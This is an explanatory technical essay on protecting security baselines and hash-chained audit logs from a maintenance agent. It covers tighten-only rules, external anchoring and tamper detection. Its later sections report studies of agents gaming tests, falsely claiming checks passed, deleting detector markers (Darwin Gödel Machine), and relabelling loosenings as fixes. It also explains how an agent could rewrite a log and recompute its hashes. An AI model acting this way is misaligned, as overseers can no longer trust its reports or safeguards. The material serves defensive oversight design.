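Tripwire has an interactive mode for updating its database. It asks about each changed file and leaves the existing database in place until the administrator installs the new one. Kim and Spafford write that updating "should not be overly automated", because reviewing an update matters as much as reviewing a report of changes. They suggest keeping the database on read-only media and installing updates while nobody else can use the machine. The equivalent for the shop would be a separate account that holds the baseline and accepts changes only from the owner.

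The first baseline needs as much care as later ones. Kim and Spafford advise recording it from a clean copy of the operating system on a machine with no network connection. A baseline recorded from a machine that has been in use for years will include whatever its users have changed. Magpie had a mild version of this problem when contributors inherited one maintainer's settings. Its threat model now states that shared settings are a floor for contributors to build on, never a copy of one person's configuration.

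Under a tighten-only rule, the agent may update the baseline by itself when the new record is at least as strict as the old one. It may not run a command that records everything as it stands, because the result depends on whatever is on the machine at the time.

### A fixed floor and a moving reference

If the agent updates the baseline after each tightening, the baseline becomes a moving reference that matches the last accepted version. A fixed floor is a minimum that doesn't change when the accepted version does. The two can differ. Suppose the shop uses both for its lockout limit, with the floor at 5 failed logins.

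| Day | What happens | Moving reference | Fixed floor of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The agent lowers the limit from 5 to 3 | Accepts the change and moves to 3 | Passes |
| Tuesday | The agent asks to go back to 5 | Holds the change for the owner, who refuses | Would pass |
| Wednesday | The owner approves a limit of 8 by mistake | Moves to 8 | Fails |
| Thursday | The agent lowers the limit from 8 to 6 | Accepts the change and moves to 6 | Still fails |

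Tuesday's example supports using a moving reference, since a floor alone would let the agent undo its own emergency measure. Wednesday and Thursday show why a floor is useful too. After one mistaken approval moves the reference, a change to 6 counts as a tightening because it is compared only with the mistaken value, even though 6 is laxer than anything the owner meant to allow.

The shop should use both a baseline and invariants, as Magpie in effect does. Each approved change updates Magpie's baseline, but its invariants change only when someone edits the lint's code. For Codex and OpenCode, sandbox-lint checks only the invariants, partly so that projects can keep unrelated settings in the same files. That is a reasonable compromise for a tool that many projects share, but a project can loosen its settings to the minimum the invariants allow and the lint will still pass.

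A floor works best at a value that the owner expects never to cross, with a separate procedure for changing it. If the shop set the floor at 1,000 failed logins, it would catch almost nothing. If the floor always equalled the current setting, the owner would have to change both every time, and would soon change the floor out of habit.

### Lists of old findings that should only shrink

In static analysis, which checks source code for errors without running it, "baseline" means almost the opposite of an approved minimum. When a project first uses a static analysis tool, the tool may report thousands of old problems that nobody has time to fix. Developers record these in a baseline file, and from then on the tool reports only new ones. For example, sdetkit's *Security model*, which documents a small set of development tools, describes a security check that fails only on new findings if there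 is a baseline and on all findings if there isn't.

Adding a requirement to a security baseline tightens it, but adding an entry to a list of tolerated findings loosens the check. The tool ignores one more problem with each added entry, so the list should only shrink.

A list of ignored failures may not shrink even when the code improves. Suppose the shop's owner lets the nightly check ignore a failed package update for a week. The update succeeds on the third night, but the entry stays on the list. Six months later, another update to the same package fails, and the check ignores that too. The documentation for Rush Stack, a set of tools for large JavaScript projects, explains that removing old entries lets the tool catch new violations in the same places.

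PHPStan's *The Baseline* explains that PHPStan, which analyses PHP code, reports any baseline entry that no longer matches an error, and that the user should then remove it. A setting can turn these reports off, so it belongs in the protected set. PHPStan's *Error Identifier* describes a `--fix` option that removes outdated entries automatically. ESLint's *Introducing bulk suppressions* (2025) describes a similar warning and removal command for JavaScript.

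As far as the baseline is concerned, a maintenance agent could safely run PHPStan with `--fix` on its own. It shouldn't run PHPStan with `--generate-baseline`, because this is re-baselining: it rebuilds the whole file from the current errors and would accept any new error along with the old ones. Both commands stop the warnings and change the same file, so an agent whose task is to make a failing check pass could easily choose the wrong one.

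Counting the entries isn't enough to show that the list has only shrunk. If the agent fixes one old error and adds an exemption for a new one, the count stays the same. The proper test is that every entry in the new list was already in the old one:

Tolerated(new) ⊆ Tolerated(old)

OpenClaw uses a count to keep its number of configuration options from growing unnoticed. A check fails when the number exceeds a recorded cap. To raise the cap, a developer regenerates the record, inspects the differences and deliberately commits the increase. A count works here because the developers care how many options exist. It is less suited to security findings, because one new finding can be more serious than ten old ones.

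### Testing that the check can still fail

A broken check that always passes gives the same result as a working check on a healthy system. An update may have broken it, or it may be reading an old copy of the settings. Even a careful check can contain this kind of error. Magpie's list of past problems includes a gap in how sandbox-lint interpreted file paths.

Soni solves this by giving the checker broken models that it must reject. Besides the model of Antahkarana's core that lets an action bypass the control point, Soni wrote two others. One lets a component act after a supervisor has stopped it, which the checker catches in eight steps. The other lets a component use a single-use permission twice, which the checker catches in five. The checker must return the shortest sequence of steps that leads to each violation. If it reports that a broken model is safe, the test suite fails.

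Soni calls this giving the checker "teeth", and did it for every group of invariants that later versions added. The published total is 40 broken models. In the memory part, for example, one broken model deletes a fact but keeps the records derived from it. The group for running many agents at once has 15 broken models for five invariants, because each invariant can fail in several ways.

A model can also stop matching the program it describes. To detect this, Soni replays records of the program's actions through the model and fails the build if the model rejects one. The model accepted a million artificial but legal records and rejected a forged one in which an action bypassed the control point. Both kinds of test matter because a checker that rejected everything would flag correct models as well as broken ones.

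Soni wrote the system, the checker and the broken models, and acknowledges that the results are self-graded. Each broken model tests only whether the checker catches one particular fault, and nobody can write one for a fault they haven't thought of. Still, using broken models is an easy way to detect a check that has stopped working altogether. The method would suit an ordinary baseline check even better than it suits a formal model, because bad settings files are easy to write.

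The shop could keep a small collection of them:

- a lockout limit of 10;
- a fourth permitted host;
- log retention of 30 days;
- a file with the lockout line missing;
- an empty file;
- live settings and a baseline that match, but both switch the lockout off;
- a correct copy, which has to pass.

Each bad copy should contain only one fault. If a file had both a high lockout limit and a fourth host, the check could reject it for the host alone, and a broken lockout test would go unnoticed. The matching pair tests the fixed floor, because a check that only compared the settings with the baseline would pass it. Sandbox-lint accepts the locations of the settings and the baseline as options, and its documentation recommends using them for tests like these, so nobody has to weaken the real settings to test the check.

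These files also belong in the protected set. The agent may add another bad copy without asking, because that makes the test more demanding. It should ask before removing a bad copy or adding another file that has to pass. If it added a file with a lockout limit of 10 and marked it as correct, someone would have to weaken the check to make the test suite pass.

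## Hash-chained audit logs and the checks that verify them

A log can show changes that a nightly comparison of settings misses, such as a download host that the shop's firewall allowed only from 02:06 to 02:20. Anyone who wanted to hide such a change would have to alter the log. Write protection makes that harder, and an audit chain can reveal the alteration when write protection fails.

### How the chain exposes an edit

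An audit chain depends on its hash function, H. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, require that such a function be easy to compute and that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. The logger stores a hash beside each record:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the *i*th record, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on its own record and on every earlier one. To verify the log, the check starts from h₀, recomputes each hash and compares it with the stored one.

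Suppose the shop's log for one night has five records:

| Record | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:00 | The nightly run starts |
| 2 | 02:04 | The package update fails because the firewall blocks the download host |
| 3 | 02:06 | The agent adds the download host to the firewall |
| 4 | 02:09 | The agent installs the update |
| 5 | 02:15 | All 12 security checks pass |

Someone later changes record 3 to "The agent tries the update again". The result of the check depends on what else they change.

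| What they rewrite | What the check computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Record 3 only | H(h₂ ‖ r₃′) = h₃′, but the stored hash is h₃ | Fails at record 3 |
| Record 3 and its hash | Record 3 now matches, but H(h₃′ ‖ r₄) differs from the stored h₄ | Fails at record 4 |
| Record 3 and the hashes of records 3 to 5 | Every hash matches | Passes |

Anyone can compute H, so the third edit needs no password or secret key, and computing the three hashes takes a tiny fraction of a second. The only remaining sign of the edit is that the log now ends in h₅′ instead of h₅, which only someone who already knows h₅ can notice.

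### Keeping the latest hash out of the agent's reach

The owner therefore needs a copy of the latest hash that the agent can't change. Storing one is called external anchoring.

Haber and Stornetta addressed a similar problem, how to prove when a document existed even if the service that time-stamped it was dishonest. In their scheme, each certificate includes a hash linking it to earlier certificates, and the service gives the certificates to its customers. To backdate a document, the service would have to change certificates that customers already hold. The only attack left, they write, is a fake chain "long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger". The company Surety has used the idea since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) includes 2018 photographs of the chain's latest hash printed in the *New York Times*, where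 a forger could hardly replace it.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares the main ways to anchor an agent's log. The first row below shows the simplest option for the shop.

| Where the hash goes | What the reader of the log has to trust |
|---|---|
| Write-once storage under the owner's account | The owner and the storage provider |
| A signed summary | Whoever holds the signing key |
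| A time-stamping service | The service |
| A transparency log, which outsiders can audit | The log's operator |
| A public blockchain | That the blockchain keeps running |

A signature helps only if the agent can't use the key, since otherwise it can rewrite the log and sign it again. Similarly, a second log on the same machine helps only if the agent can't rewrite it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that when an append-only log stays within the operator's own domain, outsiders in a dispute must still trust the operator. That is acceptable for the shop, where the owner is the operator and wants protection only against the agent.

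The shop probably doesn't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend one for disputes between organizations that haven't agreed on a neutral party, and say write-once storage is enough for internal audits. They estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

An attacker can rewrite anything recorded since the logger last anchored the hash. At one event per second, anchoring every 100 events leaves up to 100 seconds of the log exposed, and anchoring every 1,000 leaves up to about 17 minutes. If the shop's agent sent the owner a hash only at the end of the night, it could rewrite the whole night's log first. The service that controls the protected files should therefore anchor the log before it applies any change to them.

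### Deleting the last records

A hash chain remains valid when someone deletes records from its end. In a five-record log, for example, the first three records still match their hashes after the last two are deleted. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a test in which the check caught forged signatures and changes to an entry's time, tool and other fields, but missed deletions from the end because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

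Bindschaedler and colleagues found a similar gap when they tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions. The hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the final event. Their format stores each event's hash only in the next event, so there is no stored hash to check the last event against.

The remedy is to anchor the number of records together with the hash. If the owner holds "5, h₅", the log must have at least five records, and the hash of the fifth must be h₅. Records added since the last anchor can still be deleted unnoticed.

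### Keys that the logger erases

Sometimes the logger can't reach the outside world for hours. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a method for this case, in which a trusted machine needs only occasional contact with the one that keeps the log. Leaving out their encryption of the records, it works as follows:

1. The two machines share a secret starting key, k₁.
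2. For each record, the logger computes a tag, MAC(kᵢ, hᵢ). A MAC, or message authentication code, is a short value that nobody can compute without the key.
3. The logger derives the next key, kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ), and permanently erases kᵢ.
4. Later, the trusted machine recomputes every key from k₁ and checks the tags.

If an intruder takes over after record 5, the machine holds only k₆. The intruder can still recompute hashes 3 to 5, but can't produce the matching tags, because they can't feasibly invert H to recover k₃.

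The intruder can still delete records and write anything under the newer keys. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect entries written after the takeover. Their logger writes a closing record and then erases the last key, so that a log that stops early can be detected. The shop's logger could do this at the end of each run, so that a missing closing record would alert the owner in the morning.

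This protects earlier records from the agent if a malicious web page misleads it at 02:05. It does much less against an agent that controls the logger from the start, because that agent could keep k₁ instead of erasing it. So even with this method, the logger has to run under a separate account.

### Proving that a long log has only grown

To check that today's log extends yesterday's, the owner of a simple chain has to process every record added since. That is easy for the shop but slow for a large company. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, arranged the hashes in a tree instead. For a log of 80 million events, they estimate that proving a randomly chosen event is present might take 800 MB of data with a chain, while their prototype needed 3 KB.

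In a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, the logger hashes each record separately, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, covers everything. For seven records with hashes t₁ to t₇:

t₁₋₂ = H(t₁ ‖ t₂), t₃₋₄ = H(t₃ ‖ t₄), t₅₋₆ = H(t₅ ‖ t₆)

t₁₋₄ = H(t₁₋₂ ‖ t₃₋₄), t₅₋₇ = H(t₅₋₆ ‖ t₇)

root = H(t₁₋₄ ‖ t₅₋₇)

Suppose the log had four records yesterday and the owner kept the root, t₁₋₄. Today it has seven records and a new root. The logger sends the owner one more hash, t₅₋₇. If H(t₁₋₄ ‖ t₅₋₇) equals the new root, the first four records haven't changed. This is a consistency proof, which the owner can check without reading any records.

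If yesterday's log had only three records, the proof would need four hashes: t₁₋₂, t₃, t₄ and t₅₋₇. The owner would use the first two to rebuild yesterday's root and all four to rebuild today's. An inclusion proof uses the same idea to show that one record is in the log. For record 4, the logger supplies t₃, t₁₋₂ and t₅₋₇.

Certificate Transparency uses these proofs for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. According to its specification, RFC 9162 (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*), a consistency proof for *n* records needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes. For a million records, that is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes.

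A consistency proof compares only two given roots, so a dishonest logger could show one version of the log to the owner and another to an auditor, and each version would pass its own checks. Laurie and colleagues warn that Certificate Transparency doesn't solve this by itself. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the people who receive roots pass them on to auditors, who demand proofs that the roots belong to a single history. Crosby and Wallach also point out that tampering goes undetected if nobody ever examines the log, however good its cryptography.

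### What a chain costs an agent

Several projects built audit chains for AI agents in 2026 and measured their speed. *AuditWeave* (2026) found that a hash chain could record about 44,600 events per second on one processor core, although recording each event took 93 times as long as adding an entry to an ordinary list in memory.

| System | What the figure covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Recording one event, with chain, tree and preparation of anchors | 48 microseconds (median), compared with 20 for a plain log |
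| *AuditWeave* | Recording one event with a chain | About 22 microseconds |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | All identity, trust and logging checks for a request with one tool call | About 174 microseconds |
| Soni | All of the runtime's controls for one request | 21 microseconds |

The systems do different amounts of work on different machines, so the table can't show which is fastest. The developers also measured their own software, partly on artificial workloads. But a call to a language model often takes seconds, so even the slowest figure would be a tiny part of the total time.

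In Bindschaedler and colleagues' results, logging an event takes 48 microseconds in total, about 27 more than with a plain log, although their abstract gives 48 as the added time. Roughly one event in a hundred takes much longer, about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder signs an anchor at the end of each batch, which it could do in the background. Storage rises from 272 to 512 bytes per event, partly because the records contain more detail. The added time is not a good reason for an agent to switch the chain off.

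### Unaltered, true and complete

A valid chain with an outside anchor shows only that the anchored records haven't changed since the anchoring. The logger could still have recorded something false or left events out.

If the agent writes "all 12 checks pass" after running only 11, the hash chain will preserve the false statement. The owner needs other evidence, such as the output of the checks themselves, to find the error.

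Missing events, such as the blocked attempts that never enter OpenParallax's audit log, are harder to find because there is nothing to examine. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no analysis of the agent's own log can solve this. In one possible history, the agent sends two emails, both with permission. In another, it also sends a third without permission and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so any method that reads only the log must give the same answer for both when asked whether every email had permission, and "yes" would be wrong for the second. Hashes and signatures can't help, because they cover only what the agent submitted.

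An independent record can reveal possible omissions from a log that verifies correctly. In one of Zhao's invented cases, an agent's signed log verifies correctly and lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The discrepancy gives the company a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the agent sent the fourth email, because a person may have used the same account.

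Zhao also cites an experiment from *Hearsay*, a 2026 preprint by Dai and colleagues, who planted 28 omissions and false entries in agent records. A hash chain over the log that the agent's own software kept flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

The shop could compare the agent's log with the hosting company's record of outgoing connections, provided the agent can't edit that record. A connection to an unknown host with no matching log entry would show that the log is incomplete. The shop should also look for log entries with no matching connection, because they may be false. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents' tool calls, plans to measure the share of calls received by the service that also appear in the log. Its target is 100%, even when parts of the system crash, but it has no results yet.

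The same problem affects approvals, which a tighten-only rule depends on. In another of Zhao's cases, an agent's chat window logs that a user confirmed an email, but the company's authorization server holds no permission for that email. The agent's record shows only that someone or something triggered a confirmation under the user's account. The shop's service that guards the protected files should itself record each approval and the exact change the owner approved. Otherwise the agent could add a host and write its own record that the owner had agreed.

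### A tighten-only rule for the log

Under a tighten-only rule, the agent may record more and check more often. It may not drop events, shorten retention or skip verification.

| Change to the shop's logging | Direction |
|---|---|
| Record a new kind of event | Tightening, while there is enough disk space |
| Verify the chain every hour instead of every night | Tightening |
| Send the latest hash to a second witness as well | Tightening |
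| Stop recording commands that succeed | Loosening |
| Record that a firewall rule changed, but leave out the host | Loosening |
| Anchor the hash once a week instead of after each change | Loosening |
| Start verification at record 4 instead of record 1 | Loosening |

The condition on disk space matters because too many trivial records can fill the disk, and the logger may then stop or overwrite older records. The owner can set a limit on log volume and have the agent ask before exceeding it.

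After 90 days, the logger deletes the oldest records, so the check can no longer start from h₀. It has to start from the hash of the last deleted record. That hash needs protection too, because if the agent could choose the starting point, it could skip any break in the chain.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that authorizes agents' tool calls from a separate machine. When the retention period ends, the system erases a record's encrypted contents but keeps the row, with the decision and a hash of the contents. The chain still verifies, and the system adds a record of the erasure to it. This would resolve much of the shop's conflict between auditing and privacy, because the owner could keep a year of decisions while erasing customer data after 90 days. The remaining fields must not identify customers either.

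The log should also record the owner's actions. Soni's runtime puts every decision by a person or a model into the same chain. In the shop, this would include each loosening the owner approved, which an investigator would probably want to see first.

### Standards for agent logs

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events. According to Zhao, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the Act doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection for the log, so an ordinary text file might satisfy the logging requirement.

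The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, requires audit records to be tamper-evident in its September 2026 draft on identity for AI agents, known as AIMS. Zhao points out that the draft's minimum fields include the requested action but omit details such as an email's recipient. An organization that followed only the minimum could log firewall changes without naming the hosts. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe another IETF draft, which defines a log format with a hash chain and optional signatures but no outside anchor.

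These drafts are not yet binding. Two other AI logging standards, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, were also close to completion in September 2026.

### When the chain breaks

A mismatch can come from tampering, but it can also occur when a power cut interrupts a write, two programs add records at once, or an upgrade changes how the logger encodes a record. JSON, a common log format, allows several encodings of the same data, each with a different hash, so Bindschaedler and colleagues chose a stricter format.

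Whatever made the check fail, a maintenance agent may treat the failure as a fault to repair. The quickest repair is to recompute every hash from the break onwards. The check then passes, but an attacker would recompute the hashes in the same way to hide an edit.

Recomputing the hashes also destroys evidence that could identify the original record. Suppose someone changed only record 3, and the stored h₅ still matches the owner's copy. Records 4 and 5 verify against the stored hashes, so the damage is confined to record 3. If a backup contains another version of that record, the owner can compute H(h₂ ‖ backup version) and confirm that it is the original if the result equals the stored h₃. Once the agent has replaced h₃ with h₃′, the original fails this test and the altered record passes.

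The correct response preserves the damaged log:

1. Copy the whole log, including its stored hashes, to storage the agent can't change.
2. Alert the owner, and report where the first mismatch is and what kind it is. The check in *aiAuthZ*, for example, distinguishes a gap in the numbering, a wrong previous hash and a record that doesn't match its own hash.
3. Start a new chain. Its first record should explain why the old one ended and include a hash of the damaged file.
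4. Find the last outside hash that the old log still matches. The records up to that point are unaltered since the anchoring, and the owner should treat later ones as unverified until someone has examined them.
5. Let a person decide whether to reconstruct anything, and keep the reconstruction beside the damaged log instead of overwriting it.

The agent can start the first three steps at night without asking, because they only add records. It should not delete the old log to free disk space, even though a new chain is running.

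When records are missing, Schneier and Kelsey say the trusted machine should consider both that the other machine may have done something improper without recording it and that it may have acted properly but lost the record. Zhao also treats a lost log as a problem in its own right, but not as proof of a violation. The shop's owner should therefore check the firewall and the other live settings, and ask whether the server lost power that night.

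If the log no longer matches the outside hash, the agent must not update that hash to clear the warning. Such re-baselining could remove the last sign that anyone had changed the log.

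## When an agent presents a loosening as a fix

Recomputing the hashes of a damaged log is one example of a wider problem. A maintenance agent's task is often to make an error disappear, and sometimes a safeguard raises that error. Relaxing the safeguard makes the error disappear, so the agent can truthfully call the change a fix.

### Why relaxing a safeguard is often the shortest repair

Suppose a check C raises an alarm because the system's current state, s, is in Flag(C), the set of situations that C reports. The alarm stops if the agent does either of these:

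- change the system, so that its new state s′ is outside Flag(C);
- change the check to C′, so that the old state s is outside Flag(C′).

An agent told to clear an alarm can repair the fault or change the check, and changing the check is usually quicker. In the shop, properly repairing the failed update means finding out why the packages host redirects visitors, and perhaps waiting for the supplier to answer. Allowing the download host through the firewall takes one line, and the agent sees the update succeed a minute later.

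The wording of the task can add to the pressure. *RETRACE* (2026) studies agents that repair failures in continuous integration (CI), the automatic building and testing of each proposed change. Under one of its prompts, the agent should make "the smallest complete repair" and may repair tests and configuration, among other things, but may not change the workflow files that define the CI process. These are sensible instructions, since a failing test is often just out of date. But the agent has to decide whether the test reveals a bug or is itself wrong, and editing the test may well be the smaller change.

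An agent also has no reason to return to a check once it has been loosened. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark by Shang and colleagues on which three coding agents could repair failing tests. The agents did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the program's current behaviour, because they rely on failures to prompt them to act.

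An agent can present a loosening as a fix without intending to deceive. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave coding agents small programming tasks and graded the results with hidden tests. A one-page rules file required them to add idempotency keys, which stop a repeated request from taking effect twice, and to do exactly what the task required. OpenAI's Codex added the keys, although the tasks didn't require them. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported that the work was finished and all tests had passed, although its code failed more than half of the hidden tests.

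Codex's own tests passed, so that part of its report was accurate. Dhuri does not infer intent from the gap. The 11 steps came from only four repositories, and each task ran once, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen.

If an agent intends to deceive, its description of a change is no longer useful evidence. An agent that has misjudged a repair will probably answer correctly when asked whether the change permits anything new, but a deceptive one would choose whatever wording satisfies the reviewer. It might also weaken safeguards that had never raised an error, so the owner couldn't find its changes by looking at recent failures. Clearer instructions and an easy way to report a faulty safeguard help with misjudged repairs but do little against deception. Controls that don't rely on the agent's description work in both cases, so the owner can choose them without first determining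 whether the agent intends to deceive.

### Five forms of the same change

| Form | Example in the shop | How the agent might describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Widening an exception | The firewall permits every server under the supplier's domain | "Support the supplier's new download servers" |
| Raising a tolerance | The backup check accepts 5% missing files instead of 1% | "Adjust the threshold to normal levels" |
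| Calling a check flaky | A check runs three times and passes if any run passes | "Make an unreliable check stable" |
| Narrowing a check's scope | The nightly comparison skips the firewall's rule file | "Exclude a file that changes during updates" |
| Relabelling a protected change as routine | Log retention falls from 90 days to 30 | "Routine disk clean-up" |

An exception usually covers more than the case that prompted it. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that handles warnings from a static analysis tool. When the agent judges a warning to be a false alarm, it can silence warnings on one line of code or in a whole section. It is prompted to prefer the single line, because an exception for a section may also hide other warnings, including ones that later code would raise. Even a single-line exception silences every kind of warning on that line.

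Raising a tolerance is re-baselining applied to one number. If 4% of the shop's files are missing from tonight's backup, raising the limit to 5% clears the alarm, but it also makes a 4% loss acceptable on every later night.

**Flaky checks.** A flaky check sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to what it checks, such as a slow network. Running it again is a common and often reasonable remedy. Suppose each run fails with probability q, independently of the others, and the check alerts the owner only if all n runs fail. The chance of an alert is then

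qⁿ

If an alert requires three failed runs in a row, a 10% rate of false alarms falls to 0.1%. But some real faults are intermittent too. If a firewall fault shows up in half the runs, the chance of an alert falls from 50% to 12.5%. The agent's label is therefore a claim about the cause of the failures, and someone needs to check that cause before accepting the label.

A check can keep its name and schedule while examining less. For example, programmers often write tests that replace a real component with a stand-in, called a mock. This makes the test faster, but it no longer exercises the real component. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents add proportionally more mocks than other contributors to the same repository, 36% compared with 28%. It leaves the effect on test quality to later research.

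A repair to a review process can also narrow the review. Razzhigaev and colleagues describe a long-running Ouroboros agent whose deep reviews of its own code kept aborting because the material exceeded the model's input limit. The agent wrote a new method of assembling the material that limits its size and favors files with many connections to the rest of the code. This was probably a good repair, since an aborted review checks nothing. But under the size limit some files may get less attention, including small scripts that enforce a safeguard, because these may have few connections. Under a tighten-only rule, the agent should classify such a change as mixed and refer it to a person.

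An agent can avoid approval by relabelling a change if the label determines who has to approve it. Keats's practitioner's guide, *Self-Modification Under Governance*, sorts an agent's changes to itself into four tiers, from routine changes that need no approval to safety-critical ones that need a person's approval. Keats warns that the most dangerous violation is an agent moving a change from the safety-critical tier to a lower one. Yet the guide's examples of routine changes include skip conditions and metric thresholds. If a skip condition decides whether a security check runs, changing it could switch the check off without any mislabelling. Sorting changes by kind leaves this gap, as it does with SlowMist's red and yellow lines, and the direction check closes it.

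### A description in which every statement is true

In this invented example, the packages host is `packages.example.com`, and the firewall blocked the download host, `eu.packages.example.com`. The shop's agent has repaired the failed update and left the following description.

| The agent's description | Actual effect |
|---|---|
| "Fix the failed package update." | The update installs, including its security fix. |
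| "The supplier now serves downloads from a regional host." | None. This is background, and it is correct. |
| "Update the firewall entry to cover the supplier's domain." | The server can connect to any host under `example.com`, and the entry remains after the update. |
| "Stop reporting redirects as failed updates." | The nightly check ignores every redirect, including one to an attacker's machine. |
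| "All 12 checks pass." | One of the 12 can no longer report the problem it found last night. |

An owner skimming this would probably approve it. The description gives the purpose of each edit but not its scope. "Cover the supplier's domain" could mean one new host or thousands, and the owner would have to read the rule itself to find out which.

Both edits loosen the baseline, so they go to the owner. The request should include a summary that software computes from the two versions, such as "newly permitted: any host ending in `.example.com`". The agent's explanation can go below the summary, since the owner also needs to know that the supplier has moved its downloads.

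### Experiments with failing checks

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) had a language model edit the tests in ordinary programming tasks to contradict the written specification. One expected result is wrong in the "one-off" version, while two tests require incompatible results in the "conflicting" version. The main instructions told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so every pass counts as cheating.

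On 349 tasks adapted from SWE-bench, which uses real problems from open-source projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. On a set of mostly self-contained programming puzzles, it passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions. When agents could submit several times and see which tests had failed, the average pass rate across all models on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%, so repeated failure seems to make shortcuts somewhat more likely.

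Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that recognised a particular test or made a comparison succeed regardless of the values. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

On the puzzles, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting versions with a loosely worded prompt and on 1% with the strictest. On the SWE-bench tasks, a stricter prompt reduced its cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. Maintenance work is more like the SWE-bench tasks, since both involve many files and a system that somebody else built.

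*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) found a similar limit in agents that set up software. Some replaced a missing dependency with their own substitute. Telling them not to do this made it less common but didn't prevent it, and some agents broke the rule just after quoting it. The samples were small.

Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested newer models as agents that couldn't edit the projects' rule files. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects. Most of the defects broke project rules, such as a ban on printing to the console from certain code. Three Claude models then reviewed each change five times and fixed what they found. An agent could remove a defect properly or delete a file the change had added, which also removed the new feature.

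| Model, working alone | Proper repair | New feature removed |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (small) | 35 of 125 runs | 13 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 59 | 31 |
| Fable 5.1 (large) | 56 | 44 |

Counting every run in which the defect was gone would give the large model a success rate of 80%, but it made a proper repair in only 45% of runs. In the same study, agents received findings from an external checker, which also warned them when they removed a file that the change had added. With that warning switched off, removals rose from 7 to 19 runs for the small model, from 2 to 29 for the medium one and from none to 17 for the large one. Wynter's company makes the checker, so an independent replication would be valuable.

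These agents removed what broke the rule instead of loosening the rule. An owner should expect this when an agent can't change the safeguard. The shop's agent may be unable to edit the backup check, but it could still delete the unreadable file that makes the check fail.

Agents working alone also tended to edit changes that had no defect. If a task implies that something needs fixing, the agent will often find something to change, and in the shop that could be a working safeguard.

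### Gaming a test and weakening a deployed safeguard

Most of the experimental evidence concerns tests that grade an agent's work. Gaming such a test produces a false result for one task, whereas weakening a deployed safeguard leaves the system exposed afterwards, including to people and programs unrelated to the task.

An agent can fake a result without loosening a safety baseline, or the reverse. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that in one of 445 benchmark trials, Ouroboros had passed by putting the expected web content in place without building the system that was supposed to publish it. They asked the benchmark's maintainers to score that trial as zero. The result was false, but the agent hadn't weakened any check. Conversely, an agent might honestly complete an update but leave a firewall rule wider than before.

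The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, measured two kinds of tampering while training a coding model. An automated review flagged 3.69% of attempts for tampering with tests, which includes weakening an assertion or changing an expected result, and 8.25% for tampering with the software that runs the tests. These attempts succeeded 47% and 41% of the time, respectively, compared with 60% for all attempts. Tampering therefore brought no visible advantage in that environment, though agents may tamper mostly when a task is already going badly.

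A grading system can discard the agent's edits and run its own copy of the tests, as Zhong and colleagues did in their read-only condition. In the shop, the edited check runs the next night, and the original is restored only if the owner has arranged for that. The same rate of tampering is therefore more serious in maintenance than in a benchmark. The rates Zhong and colleagues measured don't apply to maintenance, though, because they chose tasks with no legitimate solution, and most maintenance tasks have one.

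The Darwin Gödel Machine falls between the two cases. In a 2025 paper of the same name, Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe it as a coding agent that rewrites its own code and is tested after each change. In one experiment, they wanted to stop the agent from claiming to have used tools it had never run. Their detector relied on markers that the agent's software logged when a tool ran. One variant of the agent raised its score by removing the markers, although its instructions forbade this. Without the markers, the detector could not identify invented tool use and reported none.

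The detector's code did not change, so protecting only the detector would not have caught the change. Tracing the detector's inputs would have put the markers on the protected list too. The incident was a gamed score in a research experiment, but the markers also stayed missing from the variant's software, much as a maintenance agent would carry forward a log that no longer recorded certain events.

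### Evidence from ordinary software projects

Field studies are less alarming than the experiments. Milanese and colleagues compared 18,375 pull requests in which a coding agent took part with 95,759 that showed no sign of one. All were merged (accepted into the project) between January 2025 and April 2026, across 391 Java repositories. For changes of similar size within the same repository, pull requests involving an agent had 24% to 30% lower odds of modifying existing tests and 23% to 49% lower odds of deleting tests. Agents added new tests more often, and when they modified a test, they were more likely to add an assertion.

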